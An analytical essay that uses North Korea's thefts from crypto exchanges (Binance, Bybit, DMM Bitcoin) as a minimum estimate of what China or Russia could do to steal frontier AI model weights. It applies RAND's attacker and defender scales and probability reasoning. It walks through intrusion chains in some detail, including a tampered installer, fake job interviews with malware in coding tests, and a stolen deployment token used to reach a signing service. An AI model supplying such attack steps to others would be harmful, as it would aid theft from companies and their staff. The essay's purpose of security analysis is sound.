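# North Korea's hacking record as a minimum estimate of what states could do to AI developers

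## What is the argument, and who are the actors in it?

North Korea is a poor country under heavy international sanctions, and hacking has become one of its government's most important sources of revenue, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea’s hackers supercharge crypto heists with AI skills* (2026). Its hackers rob cryptocurrency exchanges, where people buy, sell and store digital coins. Many of these companies are rich, and all have good reason to guard their money. The FBI blames North Korea for the largest theft so far, about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance in October 2026, according to Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026).

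Frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, hold trained models that a thief could steal over a network. There is little direct evidence of how safe those models are from China or Russia, because nobody has publicly caught a state stealing one. North Korea's hacking record offers indirect evidence. If a poor and isolated state can do what North Korea has done, states with larger intelligence services should be able to do at least as much. By this reasoning, the record is a minimum estimate of what those states could do.

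### The argument in four premises

1. North Korea has beaten well-funded defenders.
2. Frontier AI developers are not much better defended than the firms North Korea has robbed.
3. China and Russia are at least as capable as North Korea at this kind of intrusion.
4. China and Russia would put a comparable effort into robbing an AI developer.

Conclusion: China and Russia should do at least as well against AI developers as North Korea has done against its victims.

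The reasoning goes by two comparisons. First hold the victim fixed and change the thief: what North Korea can take from an exchange, China could take too, if it tried as hard. Then hold the thief fixed and change the victim: what China could take from an exchange, it could take from an AI developer with similar defences. Write *s* for the chance of success given an attempt, meaning the probability that a serious campaign against a given target obtains what it was after. The chain is then:

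*s*(China, AI developer) ≈ *s*(China, exchange) ≥ *s*(North Korea, exchange)

The argument depends a good deal on the "≈". If AI developers defend themselves somewhat better than exchanges do, the conclusion can still hold, but only if China's advantage over North Korea is at least as large as the developers' advantage over the exchanges. An error in premise 2 or 3 therefore matters less when the other premise holds by a wide margin.

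The chain also covers only what happens once a campaign is under way. The chance that China steals from a particular developer within, say, five years is roughly the chance that it tries multiplied by *s*. Premise 4 therefore has to establish how likely an attempt is, as well as the level of effort. The objection that China and Russia have more diplomatic standing to lose bears on the likelihood of an attempt. The objection that North Korea specialises in theft bears on premise 3, since a state can have stronger cyber forces overall and still be worse at theft.

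Nobody seems to have published this argument about AI developers in full. It is reconstructed here from partial statements, most of them by people making other points. The research organisation RAND comes closest. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) notes that even organisations that had spent heavily on security, including American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft, suffered severe breaches. It also cites North Korea's spending on cyber operations, alongside figures for the United States and China, as one sign of how large state operations can be. But this groups North Korea with the strongest states and does not use the weaker state to set a minimum for the stronger ones.

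Part of the comparison between thieves comes from Banerjee, who writes about the theft of AI models. He considers whether AI tools might let weak groups attack developers, but sets the worry aside because nation states "would be worse and scarier". *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, is a source for premise 2. The speaker guesses that most frontier developers have adequate security against opportunistic criminals and are only now reaching the level that stops organised ones, but concedes that no developer states this publicly.

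Joshua Saxe, the chief technology officer of the security firm Abundant Security, made another part of the argument in response to the Binance theft. Yaffe-Bellany and Volz quote him in *Binance's $6.3 bn hack signals the start of a risky era*. He thinks that North Korea had the skill for such a theft before AI tools existed, and that many more actors can attempt one now. But he is concerned about newcomers to cryptocurrency theft, and does not mention great powers or AI developers.

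### What an AI developer has that a state might want

A trained AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model if they also know its architecture (the structure the numbers fit into) and have the necessary computers. A developer also has training data, source code and what RAND calls algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper to train.

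RAND gives two reasons for concentrating on weights. First, they are the product of everything expensive about developing a model. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now several generations old. A thief who has the file avoids that expense and needs only the architecture and enough computing power to run the model. The architecture is harder to keep secret, and it may be possible to work it out from the weights. RAND put the running cost in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. The thief can then use the model with none of the developer's restrictions or monitoring. Second, weights are easier to defend than the alternatives. An engineer can memorise an architecture, but weights fill terabytes, so an unauthorised copy is easier to notice, and few people in the company need to read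 the whole file.

There is a serious case that algorithmic insights are worth more to a thief than model weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report, note that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Stolen weights give a thief one finished model, while a stolen training method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, if the thief has the computers, data and engineers to use it. China has AI companies that could use such a method; the RAND report discusses DeepSeek, whose models rivalled leading American ones on several benchmarks. Russia is worse placed, and Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, doubts that it could even make money by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and the scale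 to compete with OpenAI on price.

Weights still make the better main case for testing the argument. Copying them is a definite event, like emptying a wallet, whereas insights leak gradually through conversations, documents and departing staff. Weights are also the cautious choice. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat protecting weights as a prerequisite for protecting insights, so a state that can get a company's weights can probably get many of its insights too, though a state that can get the insights can't necessarily get the weights.

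The motive for stealing model weights differs from the motive for stealing from cryptocurrency exchanges. Coins are money, or nearly so, while weights are useful mainly to someone who wants to run the model. North Korea may want to do that too. *Lazarus Doesn't Need AGI*, an essay by the security company Recorded Future, argues that more capable models would let North Korea's hackers carry out more intrusions in the same working hours. North Korea might therefore steal weights itself, but the argument uses its hacking record only as a minimum estimate of what states could do.

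### North Korea's hackers and their names

Almost all of North Korea's hacking comes from the Reconnaissance General Bureau, its foreign intelligence agency, according to *Demystifying the North Korean Threat* (2025), a guide by the cryptocurrency investment firm Paradigm. A separate body, the Munitions Industry Department, runs the nuclear missile programme and is the main source of the North Koreans who take remote IT jobs with foreign companies. North Korea's government denies all of it, and in March 2026 its foreign ministry called the American accusations "absurd slander", according to Financial Express' *What is TraderTraitor?* (2026).

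The groups' names come from security firms and government agencies, which collect traces of intrusions, sort them into clusters that seem to come from the same attacker, and label each cluster. Three of these labels matter most here.

TraderTraitor is the FBI's name for the activity behind the thefts from Binance and, in February 2025, from the exchange Bybit. In its Bybit notice, the FBI (2025) applied the name to "this specific North Korean malicious cyber activity", which leaves open whether one fixed team is behind it. Other sources use the name more loosely. Radcliffe (2026), in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*, describes an ongoing campaign. According to Financial Express, an eleven-nation group that monitors sanctions on North Korea treats the name as code for a unit of the spy agency tasked with stealing cryptocurrency. Experts told The Straits Times that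 the unit may have only a dozen or so members. It picks large targets, studies how they move funds, and often gets in by deceiving an employee with high-level access, for instance with a lucrative job offer.

Kimsuky is a North Korean hacking group that gathers intelligence. The US Treasury sanctioned it in November 2023 as a cyber-espionage group under the Reconnaissance General Bureau, according to 24tv.ua's Russian-language report *Хакеры из Северной Кореи автоматизировали свои атаки с помощью ИИ*. The South Korean firm Genians has since found that Kimsuky runs AI models on its own servers, where it can search stolen documents and no outside company can cut off its access. North Korea therefore hacks for intelligence as well as money, although thefts of money dominate the public record.

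*With AI's help, North Korean hackers stumbled into a near-undetectable attack* (Help Net Security, 2026) explains that members of Famous Chollima get hired by posing as ordinary remote IT workers. *North Korea accounts for almost half of all attacks against tech industry* (Collins, 2026) reports that they work inside Western technology firms and send their salaries home. An apparent offshoot poses as an employer instead, offering jobs to software developers and hiding malware in the coding test. Of the three groups, Famous Chollima has the most obvious bearing on AI companies, which also hire programmers, and RAND lists planting job candidates among the ways to steal model weights.

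"Lazarus", the most famous name of all, is also the least exact. The security firm Novetta introduced it in 2016 after studying the hack of Sony Pictures, according to Paradigm, and it has since spread to much of what North Korea does online. Sources disagree even about how it relates to TraderTraitor:

- Blockworks' *FBI flags imminent sale of $40M in stolen crypto funds* treats the two as names for the same actors.
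- TechRadar's *FBI confirms it thinks North Korean hackers hit Binance* (2026) makes TraderTraitor one of many sub-groups of Lazarus.
- Paradigm lists them side by side as separate products of the Reconnaissance General Bureau.

Sources also disagree about who runs Contagious Interview, a fake-interview campaign. TechRadar attributes it to Lazarus, while Paradigm attributes it to the IT workers of the Munitions Industry Department. Such disputes are hard to settle because several North Korean clusters use the same malware.

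The ambiguity about who "Lazarus" refers to does little harm to premise 1, because the hackers are tied to the same government under every meaning. It matters a good deal for premise 3, because "China is at least as capable as Lazarus" could mean at least as capable as a dozen specialists or as a force of thousands, and those claims need different evidence.

### RAND's scales for attackers and defenders

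"At least as capable" and "not much better defended" are vague, but RAND's 2024 report offers a way to make them more precise. It sorts attacks into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. The categories describe operations, so one state may run an OC4 operation against one target and an OC5 operation against another. Each category has a title, but RAND warns that the title is only an intuitive example and that the definition overrides it. The table quotes RAND's titles and sets out the terms of each definition.

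| Category and title | People | Time and budget | Starting position | Who runs such operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: "Amateur attempts" | One person with "some limited professional expertise in information security" | Several days; up to $1,000 | No existing infrastructure or access to the target | Many hobbyists; experienced hackers making completely untargeted attacks |
| OC2: "Professional opportunistic efforts" | One person "broadly capable in information security" | Several weeks; up to $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure; no access | Many professional hackers working alone; capable groups on untargeted or lower-priority attacks |
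| OC3: "Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats" | Ten experienced information security professionals; alternatively, an insider with far fewer resources | Several months; up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; an insider has significant access | Many world-renowned criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| OC4: "Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions" | 100 people with experience in cybersecurity, human intelligence, physical operations and other relevant fields | A year; up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure; state resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
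| OC5: "Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions" | 1,000 people with "experience and expertise years ahead of the (public) state of the art" | Years; up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built up over decades; the same state resources | The most capable states, for the handful of operations they prioritise most |

Every definition begins "roughly less capable than or comparable to", so the figures are upper limits. The budgets cover only the specific operation, not the infrastructure a state has already built. This makes it hard to place an attacker by team size alone, and where North Korea belongs is a separate question.

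The matching scale for defenders has five security levels, SL1 to SL5.

| Level | What the system can do, in RAND's terms |
|---|---|
| SL1 | "can likely thwart amateur attempts" (OC1) |
| SL2 | "can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts", where the attack is untargeted or of moderate effort (OC2) |
| SL3 | "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats" (OC3) |
| SL4 | "can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions" (OC4) |
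| SL5 | "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations of the most capable institutions (OC5) |

The FAR.AI speaker guessed that most frontier developers are finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4.

RAND says that an SL4 system will likely stop most OC4 operations, but its wording is weaker for SL5, the top level, where it describes only what someone "could plausibly" claim. Stopping most operations is also limited protection against an attacker who can try again, and RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. If a defence stops nine in ten attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. This figure is only an illustration, because real attempts on one company are not independent. The defender learns from each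 attempt it detects, and the attacker learns too.

RAND based the scales on interviews with 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff of frontier AI companies. The experts agreed fairly well about what weaker attackers can do. They agreed much less about attackers at OC4 and OC5, the levels that any claim about China and Russia must concern.

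## What has North Korea achieved against well-funded firms?

The argument's first premise is that North Korea has beaten well-funded defenders. A rich victim may still have weak security, so the strength of each victim's defenses matters more here than the amount stolen.

The Binance theft is the best test, because it is the largest and Binance has described in some detail how it happened. The company was well funded. It had 335 million registered users and, as of its 2025 annual report, about $162.8 billion of assets in custody, according to Cybernews' *Binance hack*.

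Owning cryptocurrency means controlling the secret key that signs transfers of the coins, and a wallet stores that key. Exchanges keep some coins in hot wallets, which stay online so that customers can withdraw quickly, and others in cold wallets, whose keys stay offline. Binance also has an internal signing service that authorises transfers from its wallets. The thieves needed to make that service sign their transfers.

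### From a tampered installer to the signing service

Binance published an incident report on 3 November 2026, five days after the theft. Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* is the fullest summary of the report and describes a campaign with four stages.

In June, an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallet infrastructure searched for a popular AI coding tool and ended up installing a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program Mac users rely on to install other software. Binance's security team noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials. The intrusion failed, but by then the attackers had learned what his job was and who worked with him, so they knew which people were worth attacking next.

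In September, the attackers approached a different engineer through a legitimate job site, where his profile mentioned Binance. A supposed project director arranged two interviews. The Free Press Journal's *How Did Binance Get Hacked?* reports that the first was a live video call with a supposed HR representative, who shared a social media account full of personal photos and videos to win his trust. The second was on a chat app, with the "CEO" of a company that did not exist. Near the end, the engineer agreed to download a coding assignment onto his work computer. The assignment contained malware that Binance's security software did not detect, which gave the attackers a foothold inside the company.

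**20 October.** The attackers used that computer and an internal Binance AI tool to take control of two more engineers' machines. One belonged to the engineer they had first caught in June, and the other to a software engineer who worked on the wallets. On the first engineer's machine they found a deployment permission, a digital token that allows its holder to start new programs on Binance's servers. Head Topics' *Binance reports $9 billion North Korea hack involving fake job interviews* points out that Binance did not specify what the AI tool was or how the attackers used it. This is the most important gap in the account, because this step turned one employee's mistake into a breach of the wallet team.

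On 29 October, the attackers used the stolen credentials and the deployment permission to run their own program on Binance's servers. Through it they reached the signing service and sent funds out of Binance's wallets. On the Ethereum network, they also used a legitimate feature that lets an account delegate some of its powers to a program. This gave a program they ran partial control of one hot wallet without their having to steal its key. They could therefore keep moving funds after Binance halted withdrawals, according to Fakti.bg's *Binance reveals details of large-scale cyberattack* (2026). Binance removed the delegation the next day.

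News reports say the theft took four minutes, 20 minutes or four hours, depending on what was timed. The thieves moved 233 million units of one coin, XRP, out of five wallets in four minutes. The analysis firm TRM Labs found that most of the money left within about 20 minutes. The whole attack ran for about four hours.

This account is preliminary and comes from the victim. Binance at first suspected a single engineer's laptop and only later found the other breaches, as Help Net Security reported at the time. Binance says that independent security firms are reviewing its findings. Until they publish, some caution is warranted, because a company that has lost billions has an interest in describing its attackers as highly skilled. Some details in the press also don't match Binance's report. For example, Finance.ua's *Хакери з КНДР викрали криптовалюту на $7,4 млрд у 2026 році* (2026) says the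 hackers used AI to impersonate Binance's management, whereas Binance says the impostors posed as executives of an invented company.

### How much did the thieves take, and how much can they keep?

Security experts have called the theft the "largest bank robbery in human history", according to CBS News' *How hard is it to recover the $6.3 billion hackers stole* (2026). Binance puts the loss at about $6.34 billion. Elliptic, a firm that traces coins through public transaction records, puts it at $6.43 billion, according to The Block's *Elliptic says Binance hackers swapped stolen tokens for $124M in bitcoin* (2026). Differences in the prices used could explain the gap of under 2%, since bitcoin alone fell by more than 3% on the news. The $9 billion in the Head Topics headline appears to be the same loss in Australian dollars.

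The $6.5 billion figure that also appears in the coverage is the scope of a court order. According to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi court grants Binance $6.5-billion freezing order to recover stolen assets* (2026), a court in Abu Dhabi's financial centre issued the worldwide freezing order on 19 November, and it covers about 26,000 wallet addresses.

The thieves will keep much less than they took. Binance says that it and its partners froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion. The US Justice Department's statement in Texas Border Business' *U.S. Seeks to Recover Over $1B Stolen by North Korea* put the amount frozen, seized or returned by 23 November at over $2.9 billion. The Korea Times' *US takes action to recover over $1.1 bil. in cryptocurrency stolen* (2026) reports that the department filed a civil claim that day to more than $1.1 billion of this money, all in USDC, a coin pegged to the dollar.

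Most of the frozen money was in stablecoins, coins with a fixed value whose issuers can freeze them. Stablecoins made up 54% of what the thieves took. The thieves evidently knew the risk and hurried to exchange them, but exchanged only about $786 million before the issuers acted. Elliptic calls the 44% that Binance's partners froze extraordinarily high, compared with about 3% after the Bybit theft, according to Voice of America's *КНДР конвертувала у біткоїни понад $200 млн викраденої з біржі Binance криптовалюти*.

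That leaves at most about $3.5 billion for North Korea, which had turned almost none of it into ordinary money by early November. Elliptic found the thieves moving coins through more than 20,000 wallets on 16 blockchains, in over 65,000 transactions. Elliptic expected them to convert the rest to bitcoin in small batches, then sell it through private brokers and Chinese money-laundering networks. After the Bybit theft, the thieves took ten days to launder 499,000 ether (Ethereum's currency) and months to cash out.

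Binance has recovered far less than some reports suggest. The first stolen coins to come back were worth $27.8 million, according to Jeong's *Binance claws back first slice of $6.3 billion it lost*. Fakti.bg writes that the company "recovered" 98% of the affected assets within days, but Binance had bought replacements with its own money.

The amount North Korea took is a better guide to the risk for AI developers than the amount it kept. Issuers can freeze stolen stablecoins because they retain control over them, but a developer can't control a copy of its model weights on someone else's computers. If North Korea had copied a file from Binance instead of moving coins, the quick response would not have undone the theft.

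### Was it North Korea?

TRM Labs and another analysis firm, Chainalysis, blamed North Korea within a day of the theft. TRM Labs said it had "high confidence" in its judgment and that several features of the attack matched earlier North Korean thefts, including the one from Bybit. On 31 October the FBI also blamed North Korea and published 628 cryptocurrency addresses linked to the thieves so that other companies could block them.

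President Trump was less sure, telling reporters late the same day, "We don't know if it's North Korea," without naming another suspect. Prothom Alo's *FBI says North Korea behind USD 6b crypto theft from Binance* (2026) reports the remark and notes that he often speaks proudly of his summits with Kim Jong-un. Two days later, Kim's sister called the FBI's claim a "grave political provocation" (The Block, 2026).

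Trump's doubt doesn't seem to have changed his government's position. Three weeks later, the Justice Department still attributed the theft to North Korea in its forfeiture claim. But no court has tested that attribution. The Abu Dhabi order is against unidentified persons, and the American claim seeks to recover money rather than to try the hackers.

The attribution is probably right. The FBI and two specialist firms all reached it, and a fake job interview followed by a malicious coding test is a familiar North Korean method. But the three judgments aren't fully independent, because all three can draw on the same public transaction records. TRM Labs also relied partly on the resemblance to Bybit, so a mistake about Bybit would also weaken its case about Binance. The FBI may have intelligence that it hasn't published.

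If the attribution to North Korea were wrong, premise 1 would lose its largest example, though the earlier thefts would remain. The broader worry about AI developers might grow, because some other group would have shown the same ability.

### How good was Binance's defence?

It is fairer to judge Binance's defences by comparing them with what others had recommended before the theft than by whether they failed. If failure alone proved that defences were poor, North Korea could never count as having beaten a good defender.

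Binance lost $6.3 billion even though its security team caught the June intrusion and took the obvious precautions. The company says it also detected and stopped 57 other suspected North Korean attacks in 2026, including fake interviews, malware disguised as developer tools and fake video-conferencing apps. Changpeng Zhao, its co-founder, believes that the campaign lasted months or years and targeted hundreds of employees and systems, only a few of which were compromised.

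Those numbers don't imply that a serious North Korean campaign has a 1-in-58 chance of success, because some of the 57 may have been quick probes and others may have been part of the operation that eventually worked. Attempts are hard to count separately. Binance defeated the June intrusion, for example, but that intrusion still helped the attackers choose their later targets. The argument is about whole campaigns, and a campaign of several months succeeded against Binance.

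There is also a strong case that Binance defended itself poorly. The FBI (2024) had advised companies with access to large amounts of cryptocurrency to let devices on their networks download or run only approved programs. Two Binance engineers, months apart, were able to download and run software from strangers on their work computers. Such a restriction is awkward for programmers, who run new code all day, but Binance could have applied it to the small group of people whose computers gave access to the wallets.

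Several other weaknesses come out of Binance's own account:

- The June incident told Binance that someone was interested in its wallet team. In October the attackers took over the same engineer's computer again.
- A token that could start programs on Binance's servers was sitting on an engineer's laptop.
- The attackers held three engineers' computers for nine days before the theft, apparently without anyone noticing.
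- Once they had reached the signing service, nothing stopped most of the money from leaving in about 20 minutes.

Zhao himself wrote that "serious security failures occurred" and that some of the details were embarrassing.

Binance's description of the malware as "zero-day" also needs correcting. A zero-day is a software flaw that its maker doesn't yet know about or hasn't yet fixed, and an attacker can sometimes use one to break in without any mistake by the victim. Vulnerability analyst Will Dormann objected that there is no such thing as zero-day malware. In his reading, two employees ran malicious programs that Binance's security products failed to recognise. A real zero-day would be evidence of a rarer skill. As far as the published account shows, the attackers got in by deception and then made good use of their access, although the unexplained step through the AI tool might have taken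 more skill.

If TraderTraitor really has only a dozen or so members, the known campaign, which lasted from June to October, was roughly the size of operation that a system at SL3, the middle level of RAND's scale, should withstand. Either the defences around Binance's hot wallets fell short of SL3, or the attackers were better than the criminal groups RAND had in mind for that level. The first explanation is at least as plausible on the evidence so far, because the weaknesses above are fairly basic.

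The $6.34 billion stolen was also only about 4% of the assets Binance had in custody, according to its 2025 report. The hackers took the coins from hot wallets, which an exchange has to keep online so it can pay out. The Binance theft by itself is therefore good evidence of what North Korea can take from a system in daily use, but much weaker evidence of what it can take from storage deliberately cut off from the internet.

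### Bybit and the theft from cold storage

On 21 February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, according to the FBI. OpenZeppelin (2026), a security firm that reviews blockchain software, puts the loss at $1.4 billion and describes the theft as a cold wallet compromise.

Bybit had therefore taken the precaution that Binance's hot wallets lacked. The hackers got around it by first attacking an outside platform that Bybit relied on. According to the FBI's account in Fortune (2026), they compromised the laptop of a software developer there, stole the developer's credentials and eventually drained Bybit's assets.

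Keeping a key offline protects the key, but people still need software to approve occasional transfers from the wallet. An attacker who controls that software may not need the key. Bybit had a serious safeguard, and in this respect its defence looks better than Binance's, but its security also depended on an engineer at another company.

North Korea had taken the same route the year before. In March 2024 a hacker posing as a recruiter on LinkedIn contacted an employee of Ginco, a Japanese company that makes wallet software. The hacker sent the employee, who had access to Ginco's wallet management system, a link to a malicious program disguised as a pre-employment test, and the employee copied the code. Two months later the hackers stole $308 million from the exchange DMM Bitcoin, according to Bloomberg Law's *FBI Says North Korea Actors Stole $308 Million From Crypto’s DMM* (2024). The Record's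 *FBI attributes largest crypto hack of 2024 to North Korea’s TraderTraitor* (2024) explains that they got into the exchange through their access to Ginco. Japan's National Police Agency joined the FBI in blaming North Korea.

The DMM case reflects badly on Binance, because the FBI had publicly described the fake recruiter and the malicious job test in December 2024, almost two years before a Binance engineer fell for the same trick. It also makes North Korea's record more impressive in one way, since the hackers kept succeeding with a method that every large exchange had reason to know about. Training employees to recognise a deception evidently offers limited protection when attackers can try many employees and need to fool only one.

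### How much has North Korea stolen in total?

CertiK, a cryptocurrency security firm, counts $6.75 billion in North Korean thefts over a decade, including $2.6 billion in its final 18 months, according to Modern Consensus' *North Korean Hackers ‘Industrialized’ Crypto Theft*. This count predates the Binance theft, which alone nearly doubled the total.

Finance.ua gives annual figures, using Chainalysis data through 2025 and TRM Labs data for 2026. The change from 2025 to 2026 is less exact than the earlier year-to-year changes because firms can disagree about which thefts to attribute to North Korea. The table leaves out 2019 to 2021, when the annual total was a few hundred million dollars.

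| Year | Stolen, in US dollars | Counted by | A prominent victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 29.2 million | Chainalysis | |
| 2018 | 522.3 million | Chainalysis | |
| 2022 | 1.65 billion | Chainalysis | Ronin Network |
| 2023 | 660.5 million | Chainalysis | Atomic Wallet |
| 2024 | 1.3 billion | Chainalysis | DMM Bitcoin |
| 2025 | 2 billion | Chainalysis | Bybit |
| 2026 | 7.4 billion | TRM Labs | Binance |

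Adding Binance to CertiK's figure gives about $13 billion, and the annual figures suggest a somewhat higher total. The US Treasury's narrower count is more than $3 billion over the three years to November 2025, mostly in digital assets, diverted through malware and social engineering (deceiving people into giving access). The Treasury says no other foreign actor has matched it, as Newsmax's *Trump Admin Moves to Forfeit $15M From NKorea Hackers* (2025) reports.

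Finance.ua calculates that the 2026 thefts, which total $7.4 billion, come to almost half of North Korea's economy, which the UN put at $16.45 billion in 2023. This overstates North Korea's gain, because the total includes coins that other companies froze. Without the $2.85 billion frozen after the Binance theft, the thefts still come to a little over a quarter of the economy, before laundering costs.

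The totals are less useful for judging how often North Korea beats a strong defence, because most of each total comes from one or two thefts. Bybit accounts for about three-quarters of the 2025 total and Binance for about 85% of the 2026 total. Elliptic linked more than thirty other thefts to North Korea in the first nine months or so of 2025, which together brought in roughly half a billion dollars, or under $20 million each on average. Many of those victims were probably small companies with modest security, so these thefts show little about how a company that spends heavily on its defences would fare.

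North Korea has also carried out thefts that were larger than its typical one but much smaller than Bybit. In 2023 its hackers stole about $37 million, $100 million, $138 million and $107 million from two payment processors and two exchanges based in Estonia, Panama and the Seychelles. By November 2025 American prosecutors were seeking to return just over $15 million of that money, or about 4%, to its owners. More recent victims include Drift Protocol, a decentralised exchange, and KelpDAO, a service through which people earn returns on ether. Finance.ua lists both among the targets of the past three years. All the North Korean thefts of 2026 apart from Binance total about $1.1 billion, so these two can account for at most that much. Such services run largely on public software, so robbing one may require different skills from breaking into a company's internal network, and they are a poorer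 comparison for an AI developer than Binance is.

The record includes a conventional financial institution as well as cryptocurrency companies. Finance.ua also links Lazarus to the 2016 hack of Bangladesh Bank, the central bank of Bangladesh. That hack came two years before North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts first totaled hundreds of millions of dollars in a year.

Premise 1 therefore rests on fewer cases than the long list of thefts suggests. The main evidence is Binance and Bybit, with DMM Bitcoin as a smaller case of the same kind. Both large exchanges had a great deal to protect and had taken real precautions, and North Korea got past them within two years of each other. The two thefts show that a very rich company can know that North Korea is after its money, stop many of the attacks, and still lose more than a billion dollars. They don't show that North Korea can defeat the best security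 available, because Binance had left basic weaknesses in place and Bybit had a supplier that the hackers could reach.

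## Does North Korea's record set a minimum for stronger states?

If China and Russia are better hackers than North Korea, North Korea's record sets a minimum for what they could do, but not for how likely they are to rob any particular company, since a capable state may never try.

### The chance of an attempt and the chance of success

Take one state, one AI developer and a fixed period such as five years, and treat everything the state does to rob that developer in the period as a single campaign. Then:

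chance of theft = *a* × *s*

Here *a* is the chance that the state mounts a serious campaign, and *s* is the chance that the campaign succeeds if the state mounts one. If *a* is 30% and *s* is 40%, the chance of theft is 12%.

Companies that estimate their own cyber risk often split it the same way. Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is a method for putting a financial value on such risk. The Center for Internet Security's *FAIR* explains that the frequency of losses depends on the number of attempts and the percentage that turn into losses. The FAIR Institute's *What Is Vulnerability?* explains that this percentage is a conditional probability, like the odds of completing a poker hand, which depend on the cards already dealt. Likewise, *s* depends on who is attacking, by what method and how hard.

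The method's formal standard, the FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025), places the attacker's capability and the defender's strength only under the second factor, *s*. The number of attempts, *a*, depends instead on how often an attacker comes into contact with the target and how likely the attacker is to act. North Korea's record is evidence about its capability relative to defenders' strength, so it bears on *s*. The record also shows that North Korea is very willing to rob exchanges, but this is evidence only about North Korea's own *a*. It doesn't show whether Beijing or Moscow wants a developer's model weights enough to try to steal them.

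The two factors are related, because a government that expects to succeed has more reason to try. But this doesn't set a minimum for *a*, because a state that is nearly certain of success could still hold back for other reasons, such as the diplomatic damage from exposure.

The multiplication is also easy to get wrong because the factors are connected. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, warned that formulas of this kind can mislead governments about where to spend money on protection against terrorism. One problem is that attackers choose when to attack. Suppose a developer is careless about security half the time, when a campaign would have a 50% chance of success, and careful the other half, when the chance would be 10%. A state that can tell the difference attacks in 40% of the careless periods and none of the careful ones. On average, *a*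 is 20% and a campaign would succeed 30% of the time. Multiplying these averages gives a 6% chance of theft, but the true chance is 10% because every attack comes in a careless period. The formula works only if *s* is the average chance of success when the state actually attacks, which here is 50%.

North Korea's hackers also choose when to attack. Their success rate is unknown, but it would reflect only the targets and occasions they thought promising, so it would probably overstate their chances against a company picked at random. It would therefore be a poor estimate of the risk to an AI developer on an ordinary day. This doesn't clearly weaken the argument about AI developers, since China would also wait for a good moment.

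### Three things "lower bound" can mean

Calling North Korea's record a lower bound could mean any of three things. The table states each as a claim about China, and the same claims can be made about Russia.

| Minimum on | The claim | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | China could mount a campaign at least as good as North Korea's best | China has at least North Korea's ability in everything such a campaign needs |
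| Success given equal effort | Against the same target and with the same effort, China would succeed at least as often | The same abilities, and a China that really uses them on this target |
| Overall chance of theft | China is at least as likely as North Korea to rob a given target within a stated period | All of the above, and a China that is at least as likely to try |

The argument is strongest for the minimum on capability, because one success shows that something is possible. North Korea's hackers got from a fake job interview to Binance's signing service, so a campaign with their skills and resources can do that much. This is true however many earlier campaigns failed.

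A minimum success rate is harder to establish because it requires a count of North Korea's failed campaigns against strong defenders, and nobody has published one. Suppose, for illustration, that North Korea has run serious campaigns against 20 large exchanges and beaten two of them. The observed rate is 10%, but the minimum must be lower to allow for luck. If the true chance of success were only 1.8% per campaign, North Korea would still win two or more out of 20 about one time in twenty. If the same two successes came from only five campaigns, the observed rate would be 40% and the equivalent minimum about 7.6%.

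RAND's published scores do not supply the missing figure, because they measure something narrower than *s*. Its experts rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible 38 ways of attacking a developer are for each category of operation. The ratings are for attacks on an average technology company with only the most basic of RAND's five levels of security, and an attack counts as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if the thief never gets them. The ratings also combine ability with willingness, because RAND asked how likely an attacker would be to go through with each method given its costs and risks. Caution can lower *s* as well as *a*, since a state might decide to steal a model and still refuse to bribe an employee or break into a building to get it.

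Without a figure for North Korea's success rate, we can say only that China would succeed at least as often as North Korea. That comparison is still useful, because if a developer's security team believes North Korea would have a reasonable chance against the developer, it should believe China would have at least as good a chance with equal effort.

The argument doesn't support a minimum on the overall chance of theft, which also depends on how likely a state is to try. Suppose North Korea is 90% likely to target a certain exchange and would succeed 40% of the time, while a stronger state is only 5% likely to try but would succeed 60% of the time. North Korea's chance of robbing the exchange is then 36%, and the stronger state's is 3%. A claim that an AI developer will probably lose its weights to China therefore needs separate evidence about what China is likely to attempt.

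### Why being stronger overall isn't enough

Offensive cyber capability has several components, including skills, tools, staff, access and intelligence. One state *dominates* another if it is at least as good in every component and better in at least one. A dominant state could do whatever the weaker one did, because it can leave any extra resources unused, so the weaker state's record sets a minimum for what the stronger one could do. For example, if a dozen people can rob an exchange, a state with thousands of equally skilled hackers can assign a dozen of them to do the same.

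Being better on average does not guarantee this. The invented figures below describe a theft with three steps. Each percentage is the chance of completing a step once the earlier ones are complete.

| Step | North Korea | Stronger state |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiving an employee | 60% | 20% |
| Moving through the network unnoticed | 40% | 70% |
| Getting the goods out | 70% | 90% |
| Whole theft | 17% | 13% |

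The stronger state is better at two of the three steps and has a higher average chance of success per step, but it is less likely to complete the theft. The chances of success at each step multiply, so one weak step can cancel an advantage in the others.

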